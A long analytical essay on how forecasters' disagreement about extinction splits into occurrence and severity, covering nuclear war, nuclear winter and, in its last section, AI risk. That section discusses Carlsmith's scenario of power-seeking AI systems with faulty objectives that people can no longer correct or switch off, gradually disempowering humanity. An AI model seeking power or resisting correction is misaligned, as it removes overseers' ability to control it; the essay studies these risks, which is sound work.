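Logarithmic shares have their own drawback, which is that they can exceed 100% or be negative when two groups differ in opposite directions on the two questions. Hadshar gives separate AI medians for the fifth of each group who were best at guessing other people's forecasts (16 superforecasters and five AI experts). For 2030, these experts gave catastrophe a 0.03% chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.001%, a thirtyfold gap. For extinction, the figures were 0.0003% and 0.0001%, a threefold gap. The experts thought a catastrophe much more likely, but their figures imply it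 would be a tenth as likely to cause extinction. The formula therefore gives an occurrence share of 310% and a severity share of −210%.

Those numbers are correct but hard to interpret. It is clearer to say that a tenfold disagreement about severity cancelled much of a thirtyfold disagreement about occurrence. If the two had cancelled completely, the groups would have agreed on the probability of extinction, the logarithm of the ratio between their estimates would be zero, and the shares could not be calculated. An analyst should therefore always give the two ratios as well as the shares.

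### How the choice of event changes the split

The XPT's question about a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people adds a third, much lower level of harm. These are the medians for 2030.

| Nuclear weapons, by 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use that kills more than 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1-fold |
| Catastrophe | 0.5% | 1% | 2-fold |
| Extinction | 0.001% | 0.02% | 20-fold |

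The same forecasts give different shares for occurrence depending on which event the analyst chooses. If she chooses catastrophe, occurrence accounts for log(2) / log(20), or 23%, of the disagreement about extinction. If she chooses weapon use, it accounts for log(1.125) / log(20), or 4%.

She can avoid the choice by splitting the gap into three steps:

- Whether anyone uses a weapon accounts for 4%.
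- Whether that use leads to a catastrophe accounts for 19%.
- Whether the catastrophe leads to extinction accounts for 77%.

The definition of the event only affects whether the 19% in the middle counts as occurrence or severity. Under either definition, the two groups disagreed about nuclear extinction by 2030 mostly because of the last step.

For AI, the choice of event can reverse the result. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the AI experts. In the tournament, which did not ask them to assume AGI, the same people's median forecasts for extinction from AI were 0.225%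 and 2% respectively.

Assuming AGI therefore narrows the gap only from 8.9-fold to 6-fold. If the arrival of AGI is the event, occurrence accounts for about 18% of the disagreement and severity for 82%, almost the opposite of the split for an AI catastrophe. This calculation is rough because it ignores any extinction from AI by 2100 in a world without AGI by 2070, and because the later survey asked about extinction without specifying the cause. The two results are compatible because whether AGI would cause a catastrophe is a question about severity if the event is AGI, but about occurrence if the event is the catastrophe. The groups seem to have disagreed more about that question than about whether AGI would arrive.

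The deadline matters too. Keeping catastrophe as the event, these are the occurrence shares for all three of the tournament's dates.

| Occurrence share | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 23% | 25% | 35% |
| AI | 67% | 53% | 84% |

The share is larger for AI at every date, which is some evidence that the contrast isn't specific to 2100. But the AI share is only just over half for 2050, so it is doubtful that the AI dispute for that date is "mostly about occurrence", as it is for 2100. The figures for 2030 are sensitive to rounding. If the superforecasters' median for nuclear extinction had been 0.002% instead of 0.001%, the nuclear share would be 30%, not 23%.

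The result for nuclear weapons also depends heavily on which experts the analyst chooses. The Forecasting Research Institute gives separate medians for general experts on extinction risks and for experts in other fields.

| Nuclear risk by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied severity | Occurrence share of gap with superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% | 35% |
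| General extinction-risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 26% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% | 74% |

The experts in other fields gave a nuclear catastrophe the same probability as the nuclear experts did, but they thought it much less likely to end in extinction. Their estimate of severity was close to the superforecasters' 1.85%, so they disagreed with the superforecasters less than the nuclear experts did, and mostly about occurrence. It would be wrong to say that experts and superforecasters disagree about the severity of nuclear war without specifying which experts.

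### From two groups to many people

Comparing two medians leaves out disagreement within each group. To include everyone, the analyst can measure how far individual forecasts spread, using the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Since log risk = log p + log s for each person,

Var(log risk) = Var(log p) + Var(log s) + 2 Cov(log p, log s)

The last term contains the *covariance*, which is positive if people who give a high p also tend to give a high s, and negative if they tend to give a low s.

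Three invented panels have four experts each. In every panel, two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and two put it at 10%. Two also put its conditional severity at 1% and two at 10%. The panels differ only in how the experts' probability answers are paired with their severity answers.

| Panel | Each expert's p and s | Extinction risks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% and 1%; 1% and 10%; 10% and 1%; 10% and 10% | 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% |
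| Rising together | 1% and 1%, twice; 10% and 10%, twice | 0.01%, 0.01%, 1%, 1% |
| Opposed | 1% and 10%, twice; 10% and 1%, twice | 0.1% from everyone |

With logarithms to base 10, the variances are as follows.

| Panel | Var(log p) | Var(log s) | 2 Cov | Var(log risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rising together | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opposed | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |

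All three panels disagree equally about each question. But the panel whose answers to the two questions rise together has twice the total variance of the independent panel, and the opposed panel agrees perfectly about extinction. An analyst who looked at the two questions separately would miss these differences.

When answers to the two questions rise together, half of the variance comes from their covariance and belongs to neither question alone. Reporting the covariance separately is more informative than dividing it equally between the questions, which some analysts would do only by convention. Both answers may have a common source, such as a general view of how fragile the world is. If so, changing someone's mind about whether the catastrophe will occur might well change her view of its severity too.

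The XPT offers weak evidence that such general views exist. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. But this correlation is between different risks, not between the occurrence and severity of a single risk. Someone could give high estimates for the chance of every kind of catastrophe and still expect humanity to survive them all.

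Calculating s by division can also create a false negative covariance. Suppose an expert believes that a catastrophe has a 4% chance and extinction a 0.2% chance, so her conditional severity is 5%. If she carelessly enters 8% for the catastrophe, her p doubles and her calculated s drops to 2.5%. Across many people, errors like this make those with a high p appear to have a low s. This is a good reason for future tournaments to ask for conditional severity directly, since one error would then not affect both figures.

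### Medians, zeros and small samples

The shares calculated from the XPT use medians, and dividing one median by another doesn't give the median of the forecasters' own conditional severities. An example with three invented forecasters shows the difference.

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Conditional severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Forecaster 2 | 4% | 0.04% | 1% |
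| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median | 4% | 0.1% | 1% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 2.5%, which none of the three holds and which is two and a half times the true median. An error of that size in one group could change the 3.7-fold nuclear gap in severity to 1.5-fold or 9.3-fold. Without individual answers, we cannot tell the size or direction of the error.

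Individual answers can include zero, which has no logarithm. At least one superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2030 a probability of exactly 0%. Suppose four people put the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0%. If the analyst drops the zero, the variance of the logarithms is 0.67, but this excludes the person who disagreed most. If she replaces it with one in a million, the variance is 2.2. If she replaces it with one in a trillion, the variance is 15.7, and her choice affects the result more than the other three answers do.

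The number used to replace a zero also affects the split. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and extinction 0% has a conditional severity of zero, so replacing the zero with a very small number adds almost all of the extra disagreement to severity. The analyst could ask whether the person meant "impossible" or "too small to bother with", and ask for an upper limit if they meant the latter. If the survey is already over, she should repeat the calculation with several replacements and report how much the shares change.

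Small samples are a more basic limitation. Only 13 nuclear experts gave the forecasts behind the 35% and 65%, so a few different volunteers could have changed the result. The 4% share for weapon use is even less reliable, because only four nuclear experts answered that question, compared with 13 for catastrophe and extinction. If their median had been 9%, as it was for the five general extinction-risk experts who answered, the occurrence share would have been 27%, higher than the 23% for catastrophe even though weapon use is the broader event.

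A better analysis would start with the tournament's individual forecasts, which are public. For each person who answered both questions, the analyst would check that the probability of extinction is no higher than the probability of a catastrophe, then calculate that person's conditional severity. To estimate the effect of the small samples, she could draw 13 nuclear experts at random from the original 13, allowing repeats, recalculate the shares, and do this a few thousand times. If the severity share stayed above half in nearly all of those draws, the nuclear result would be much more convincing. This method can't correct for any bias in who volunteered.

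## Where experts disagree about nuclear war

In the XPT, the median forecasts of nuclear experts and superforecasters differed less on whether a nuclear catastrophe would happen than on whether it would end in extinction. That result rests on a small sample, so it needs checking against other evidence. Evidence about occurrence comes mainly from history and from judgments about how leaders behave in a crisis, while evidence about severity comes mainly from models of fire, smoke, climate and crops. The modelers have disagreed with each other since 1983.

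### What eighty years without a nuclear war can show

No state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since August 1945. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. It starts by treating every possible yearly risk as equally likely and then takes account of what has happened. After n years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

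m / (n + m + 1)

Under one standard starting assumption, the 80 years without a nuclear attack from 1946 to 2025 imply a 20% chance of one by the end of 2045. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives extra weight to very low and very high yearly risks, which lowers the estimate to about 10%. Both estimates cover any attack, from one warhead to an all-out war, and count 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the same as any other year without an attack.

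Near misses give some evidence about how likely nuclear war is. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that a *Lancet* commission counted 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or one every three years. At that rate, there would be about seven more in the next twenty years. Suppose each close call has the same chance, q, of turning into a nuclear war. The chance of war over those twenty years would then be 1 − (1 − q)⁷, which is 52% if q is 10% and 7% if q is 1%. It is hard to rule out either value from the past record, because even with q at 10%, the world had an 11% chance of getting through all 21 close calls without a nuclear war.

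Historians disagree about q even for a single incident. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis, when US forces used depth charges to try to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov refused to allow the launch. By other accounts, Arkhipov only helped to calm Savitsky down, and the submarine was never close to firing.

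Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, including the war of 1945, and set out 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin. In the two main groups of scenarios, a state either chooses to strike first or strikes because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. They did not estimate probabilities, which they thought would require considerable guesswork.

Even without numbers, the scenarios help show where experts disagree. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice may discourage a deliberate attack, but it also makes a launch by mistake more likely. Two experts who both put the chance of war at 5% could disagree about whether to take missiles off alert because one worries about a deliberate attack and the other about false alarms.

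### Five per cent or one per cent

Between March and August 2024, Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of nuclear experts on this question so far. The 110 experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The 41 superforecasters gave a median of 1%, and a sample of the US public gave 10%. Participants who gave high estimates mentioned wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decay of arms control. Those who gave low estimates stressed that deterrence has worked for a long time, that safety mechanisms have improved and that most nuclear states act rationally.

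A later version of the study, the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, reports the same two medians. Neither version establishes how representative the experts were. The organisers emailed 514 specialists directly and advertised through professional networks, and few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

The survey also asked about possible cruxes, such as a violent conflict between Russia and NATO by 2030. The median expert gave this a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1.8%. The median participant thought it would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. It sounds like an important source of the disagreement, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. If tripling means going from 5% to 15%, the experts' figure breaks down as

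5% = 5% × 15% + 95% × 4.47%

Replacing their 5% chance of conflict with the superforecasters' 1.8% gives

1.8% × 15% + 98.2% × 4.47% = 4.7%

So if the experts adopted the superforecasters' view of a Russia–NATO conflict, the gap would shrink by less than a tenth. The experts were more concerned about Taiwan. They gave a Chinese invasion by 2030 a 25% chance and thought it would roughly double the risk, so about half of their 5% falls in scenarios where China invades. These calculations are rough because they combine medians from different questions, but they show which cruxes are worth debating.

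The groups were much closer on how much policy could reduce the risk. Experts thought that six policies together, including a crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states, would halve it, and superforecasters thought they would cut it by 42%. But that is a reduction of 2.5 percentage points by the experts' estimate and 0.42 by the superforecasters', so the groups could still disagree about how much the policies are worth.

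### What happens after the first explosion

A death toll of 10 million usually requires more than one weapon, so some of the gap between 5% and 1% may reflect disagreement about escalation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 36 experts and skilled forecasters, in three workshops, considered invented crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would cross five further thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

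Participants' probability estimates differed widely, by twenty orders of magnitude for an attack on a US state in one China crisis. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for such an attack would be about eleven seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps explains part of this. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for all five, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Very small answers may also express little more than disbelief, as the Carnegie Endowment study acknowledges.

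Participants also disagreed about which path a crisis would take to all-out war. On average, a participant's estimates implied a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow the path they considered most likely. Yet for every crisis, participants named between five and eight different paths as the most likely. In discussion, participants sounded much less certain than their estimates implied.

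About two-thirds of the answers were optimistic about control after first use, ranking a nuclear war as most likely to stop at the adversary's regional use and least likely to reach a US state. The definition of "use" probably made control look more likely than it is, because it included a test or demonstration anywhere outside the adversary's own territory. Participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way for a crisis to go nuclear, and they didn't expect the United States to respond with a nuclear weapon. They might have been less optimistic about a war that began with a strike on a city.

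The study found no relationship between a participant's field and their estimates. This doesn't contradict the 2024 survey, because a fivefold gap between experts and forecasters would be undetectable among 36 people whose answers differed by many orders of magnitude.

Disagreement about what happens after the first nuclear explosion is about severity if the event is defined as that explosion, but about whether the event occurs if it is defined as 10 million deaths.

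### From burning cities to failed harvests

Blast, burns and radiation might kill hundreds of millions of people in a large nuclear war. Experts who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about what the smoke would do afterwards. Each step from bombs to famine has its own uncertainty.

| Link | What people disagree about |
|---|---|
| Detonations | How many weapons explode, and how many of them over cities |
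| Fires | How much of a modern city would burn, and whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm |
| Soot | How much the fires produce, and how much rises above the rain clouds |
| Climate | How far temperature and rainfall drop, and for how long |
| Food | How crops respond, and whether people ration, trade and plant something else |

The height the soot reaches matters because rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can block sunlight for years.

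The paper that made "nuclear winter" famous appeared in *Science* in December 1983. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. They thought as little as 100 megatons might have severe effects if it fell on cities. In a companion paper, biologists wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. But the climate model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, so it had no winds and no oceans to warm the land.

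In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model in *Foreign Affairs*. They found summer cooling of roughly 10 to 15°C over the northern continents, lasting weeks, which others called a "nuclear autumn". They still expected serious harm to farming, but saw no real potential for human extinction and no threshold at which the damage suddenly became severe. Neither paper included an estimate of how likely a war was, so the disagreement was only about severity.

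The dispute revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized weapons. They assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere after rain removed about a fifth of it, and found that the world would cool by about 1.25°C. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires in the same war. They found that the fires would produce about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but that only about 0.2 million would rise above the weather and there would be no nuclear winter.

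The logarithms from the previous section can show where the two groups part. Robock's group had about 25 times as much lasting soot. Its fires produced about 1.7 times as much, and a share roughly 15 times as large stayed high up:

25 ≈ 1.7 × 15

Soot production therefore accounts for about 16% of the gap and lofting for about 84%. These shares are approximate because the two groups measured height a little differently. The groups agreed about how the climate responds once soot is in the upper atmosphere. When Reisner's group put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper atmosphere in its climate model, the results were similar to Robock's.

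Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos fires had too little fuel, because the simulated area resembled an American suburb more than a dense South Asian city. Reisner's group ran further simulations and kept its conclusion. In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that smoke from densely packed fuel could rise high enough to last for years, while smoke from sparse fuel stayed low and soon washed out. This seems the most useful result in the exchange, because people can measure how much fuel there is in Karachi or Delhi before any war.

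In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated how many people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year after the war, for each of six amounts of soot. Four of the six estimates are below.

| Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
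| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The figures in the last column apply only if the soot reaches the stratosphere, which Reisner's group disputes. People who quote them tend to drop the condition. The Independent's *Nuclear catastrophe threat is ‘great and growing’* reports on an editorial by the editors of more than 100 medical journals, who wrote that a war with 250 weapons could kill 120 million people outright and put two billion at risk of famine. Those numbers are close to the third row, but anyone who accepts the Los Alamos result would expect a much smaller famine.

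The main estimates also assume that international trade in food stops. Fewer people would die if trade continued or new sources of food were found, and more would die if governments broke down. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited exchange could trigger a chain of failures in food, water, power and finance far from any explosion. Crop models leave most of this out. But even in the worst row, more than a billion people still have food, so a claim of extinction would need a further argument, which Xia and colleagues don't make.

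### What the scientific panels have settled

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, doesn't choose between Robock and Reisner. The committee ran no models of its own and didn't connect particular wars to particular outcomes. It proposed four wars for future modellers to simulate, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It noted that some earlier studies had assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, whereas about half is more likely.

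The National Academies committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in the effects on ecosystems and society. Past urban fires may not show how modern cities would burn, because materials and safety standards have changed, and nobody knows how well rubble burns. The committee recommended that several groups simulate the same war scenarios with their models and compare the results. It left out radioactive fallout, so resolving these uncertainties still wouldn't give a total death toll.

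Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided after the review, and little money seems to have followed it. In *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), his summary for a CISAC lecture at Stanford, Toon complains that no federal agency has set up a research programme. He lists measurements that would help but don't yet exist, such as satellite surveys of building volumes and samples of smoke from burning buildings. He also writes that famine could kill ten times as many people as the blasts, a toll that would approach the world's population. Toon has been on one side of this dispute for four decades, but the missing data he lists would be useful to either side.

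The United Nations is conducting its own study of the effects of nuclear war, its first broad one since 1988. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists in December 2024 and expects its report in 2027. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) lists a session in Geneva in September 2026. *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, published in November 2026 by the scientists' organisation Pugwash, describes the panel's work as still under way.

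### Whether nuclear winter divided the forecasters

In the XPT, participants who gave extinction a low probability doubted the nuclear winter models or expected people in places such as Australia and New Zealand to survive. Those who gave it a higher probability thought that cooling and the failure of farming could kill those who survived the weapons. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the experts expected more nuclear conflict than the superforecasters did, but fewer new nuclear states. Both differences were smaller than the one over extinction, which is the basis for the organisers' tentative suggestion about nuclear winter.

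Xia and colleagues' table is another reason to take the suggestion seriously. The XPT defined a "catastrophe" as an event that causes about 800 million deaths or more, and direct deaths in the table stay well below that even when 4,400 weapons are used. An expert who rejects nuclear winter could therefore expect an all-out war and still give the XPT's catastrophe a low probability. Some of the twofold gap that the previous section attributed to disagreement about occurrence may therefore be disagreement about soot.

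The threshold of 10 million in the 2024 survey avoids most of this problem. Direct deaths exceed it in every row of the table, so someone's view of nuclear winter should hardly affect the answer. Yet there the gap between experts and superforecasters was fivefold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 2024 groups also differed 3.7-fold on severity, as the XPT groups did. Occurrence would then account for

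log(5) / (log(5) + log(3.7)) = 55%

of their disagreement about extinction, instead of the XPT's 35%. The sum mixes two definitions of the event, and nobody asked the 2024 participants about extinction. But it is enough to show that the nuclear dispute may not be mainly about severity after all.

The superforecasters' figures are hard to reconcile. At the yearly rate implied by their XPT forecast for 2050, a war that kills a tenth of humanity would have about a 1.3% chance of happening between 2024 and 2045. In 2024, superforecasters gave only a 1% chance to a war that kills 10 million people, a much lower threshold. The two forecasts came from different samples two years apart, so the forecasters were not necessarily inconsistent. But if superforecasters' medians can differ that much, a twofold or even fivefold gap between groups should be interpreted with some caution.

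### How severity may lower the chance of war

So far, this section has treated the two questions as though each could change without the other. Deterrence is a reason to doubt that. Suppose a leader would gain G from an attack, and expects the enemy to retaliate with probability r and cause a loss of L. The attack is worthwhile only if

G > r × L

If the loss from retaliation is a hundred times the gain from attacking, even a 1% chance of retaliation makes the attack a bad bet. The worse a nuclear war would be, the fewer situations in which a rational leader would start one. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued along these lines that deterrence brings the probability of nuclear war close to zero.

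According to Baum and colleagues, Scott Sagan replied that wars can also start through accidents, falsealarms and unintended escalation. A leader who believes missiles are already on their way isn't weighing G against L. Fear of a devastating first strike might even make such a leader quicker to fire.

Leaders' beliefs about severity are also what deter them, and these beliefs may differ from the truth or from what scientists think. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament, which is some evidence that the science can reach leaders. But a leader who already expects to lose every major city may not be much more deterred by a famine on other continents. And if both sides are sure that neither would dare to use nuclear weapons, they may feel safer fighting a conventional war, which could then escalate to nuclear war.

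Recent history gives some support to the idea that fear restrains governments. The Carnegie Endowment study cites a report that in autumn 2022 US intelligence estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. The US warned Russia of the consequences and withheld some long-range weapons from Ukraine. Expected harm therefore affected US policy, though this doesn't establish that the risk was really 50% or that the restraint lowered it.

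For example, an expert puts the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 5%, with 4 percentage points from deliberate war and 1 from accidental war. She puts the chance that such a catastrophe would cause extinction at 2%, so the overall chance of extinction is 0.1%. New research then persuades everyone, including the leaders, that the 2% figure should be 6%.

| After the research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
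|---|---|---|
| Leaders act as before | 5% | 0.3% |
| Deliberate war becomes half as likely | 3% | 0.18% |
| Deliberate war becomes 83% less likely | 1.67% | 0.1% |

Deterrence would have to be very sensitive to the news to cancel out its effect completely. Multiplying the two answers is still correct in every row, but it would be a mistake to change the severity without asking whether the chance of war would stay at 5%.

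Deterrence also affects what kind of war an expert should imagine when she estimates how severe a nuclear war would be if one happened. If deterrence works well against deliberate attacks, most wars that occur will be accidents or wars that leaders expected to stay small. Some of these would be small, but a war that begins with a false alarm of a full-scale attack might be as large as any, so strong confidence in deterrence doesn't by itself imply a low estimate of severity.

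People draw opposite policies from the same belief. In Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, the UN panel's deputy chair, Tomonaga, hopes to persuade nuclear states to abandon deterrence by showing that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race. A supporter of deterrence could accept his claim about annihilation and conclude that the weapons are keeping the peace. Tomonaga also stated his conclusion before the panel had reported, which readers on the other side of the nuclear winter dispute are likely to remember.

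### The fear that a bomb might ignite the air

During the Second World War, physicists faced a different kind of question about extinction. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicists agreed on that outcome, so they didn't need a severity ladder and only had to determine whether it would happen.

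Hans Bethe soon worked out that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add with the energy that radiation would carry away, using assumptions that favoured ignition. The losses were greater at every temperature they considered. Even at the temperatures where the margin was narrowest, which were far beyond the reach of the bombs of the time, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. They still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

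The physicists could settle the question this way because whether nitrogen burns doesn't depend on human decisions or on how much anyone fears the result. Severity did matter in deciding whether to carry out the test. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive, that limit comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe objected to the story because he thought the calculation had shown ignition to be impossible, not merely unlikely.

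Calculations can be wrong. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients. A careful forecaster in 1945 might therefore have kept a small probability for an error in the physics, but she would still have known exactly what evidence could change her mind. For nuclear war, evidence of that kind exists on parts of the severity question, such as how smoke rises, but hardly any exists on whether a war will occur.

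### Which specialists can answer which question

An expert on Russian military doctrine may know a lot about how a war could start and nothing about the chemistry of soot, while an atmospheric scientist is likely to have the opposite strengths. The panels reflect this division only in part. The UN panel covers seven fields, from radiation to agriculture, and its task is to study a war's effects, not its likelihood. Williams and colleagues required panelists to have experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy. In the XPT, the nuclear experts forecast both catastrophe and extinction, so some were probably well outside their field on one of the two.

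Separate panels would solve that problem, at the cost of losing each person's pair of answers. A better arrangement is to let each group answer its own question about the same list of wars. The four wars proposed by the National Academies would make a good list. Strategists say how likely each war is if anyone uses a nuclear weapon, and scientists say how likely each war is to kill a tenth of humanity. Then

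P(a tenth die, given nuclear use) = sum of P(war, given nuclear use) × P(a tenth die, given that war)

Here are invented answers from two strategists and two scientists.

| Warheads | Strategist A | Strategist B | Worried scientist | Sceptical scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 10% | 15% | 20% | 1% |
| 400 | 6% | 15% | 60% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 10% | 90% | 40% |

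For strategist A's wars, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity is 9.2% with the worried scientist's figures and 2.3% with the sceptic's. For strategist B's, it is 21% and 5.7%. Switching scientists therefore changes the chance by a factor of about four, and switching strategists by a factor of a little over two. On these numbers, research on urban fires would narrow the range more than another workshop on escalation would.

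The strategists would have to give the crop scientists a war's targets and season as well as its number of warheads. Attacks on missile silos produce much less soot than attacks on cities, and a war in July damages northern crops more than one in December. The strategists would also have to say whether trade and government are likely to survive, because the crop scientists need to know who can still buy, move and distribute food.

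The groups should therefore meet once before they answer. The strategists need to hear what scientists currently tell governments about nuclear winter, since leaders' beliefs about it may affect the chance of war. Afterwards, everyone should answer both questions privately and mark which one is in their own field. The analyst can then check whether people's answers are more extreme, or closer to the group average, on the question outside their field.

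## Where experts disagree about extinction from AI

An AI catastrophe is harder for forecasters to picture than a nuclear war, in which people fire weapons and cities burn. One expert may imagine an AI-designed virus, another a takeover by a single superhuman system, and a third an economy that people slowly stop controlling. In the XPT, AI experts and superforecasters seemed to differ mainly over whether a catastrophe would happen, but changing which event counted as the catastrophe gave nearly the opposite result.

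### When losing control decides both questions

Leaders' decisions start a nuclear war, but its final death toll may depend largely on smoke and harvests. With AI, the same factor may determine both whether a catastrophe happens and how severe it becomes. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* examines a scenario in which people build capable systems with faulty objectives and then cannot correct them. The damage is limited as long as people can switch the systems off, and losing that ability both begins the catastrophe and removes the main limit on its size. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith notes, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable AI system might be.

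How much the two questions overlap depends on how fast the harm grows. If two experts both expect the first serious failure to cause extinction, they will both put the probability of extinction given such a failure near 100%, and any disagreement between them will be about whether one occurs. If they both expect failures to worsen slowly over decades, they will agree that the early ones happen and may disagree only about how severe the later ones become. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, is close to the first view. He thinks there is only a narrow range of capability in which an AI system could do enormous damage and people could still correct it.

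Carlsmith describes how many AI systems of similar ability might compete and cooperate while running most of the world's science and industry, until people no longer have a say. He doesn't assume a sudden jump in capability or a single dominant system. He compares people's position to that of chimpanzees, which have little power over their own future even though no single human rules the world. The systems might gain much of their power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. Such a catastrophe may not happen on any particular day, so it might not meet a definition that requires a tenth of humanity to die within five years.

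Gradual harm gives people more time to respond. Companies might recall products after a bad incident, and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. But he also cites climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated it in 1896. So an expert can expect harm to build up slowly without expecting it to stop early. An analyst could record that expert's view on a severity ladder with a separate date for each rung.

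### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, Carlsmith gave each of his argument's six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. A later review, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), groups the last two premises as "existential consequences". It is better to keep them apart when separating disagreements, because the fifth is a forecast and the sixth is largely a value judgment. If the event is defined as AI systems causing more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, the first four premises are about whether it occurs, the fifth is about its severity, and the sixth is about the stakes.

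The table gives Carlsmith's original figures, the medians of a group of superforecasters in May 2023, and those of the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise.

| Premise (by 2070) | Question | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Reviewers' median and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | Occurrence | 65% | 80% | 65% (25% to 90%) |
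| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | Occurrence | 80% | 90% | 80% (20% to 90%) |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | Occurrence | 40% | 58% | 65% (0.1% to 80%) |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | Occurrence | 65% | 25% | 63% (10% to 90%) |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Severity | 40% | 5% | 50% (0.5% to 95%) |
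| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | Stakes | 95% | 40% | 90% (50% to 98%) |

Carlsmith's first four figures multiply to a 13.5% chance of the event. Including the fifth gives a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power, and including the sixth gives about 5%. He called these numbers unstable and found that plausible alternatives gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

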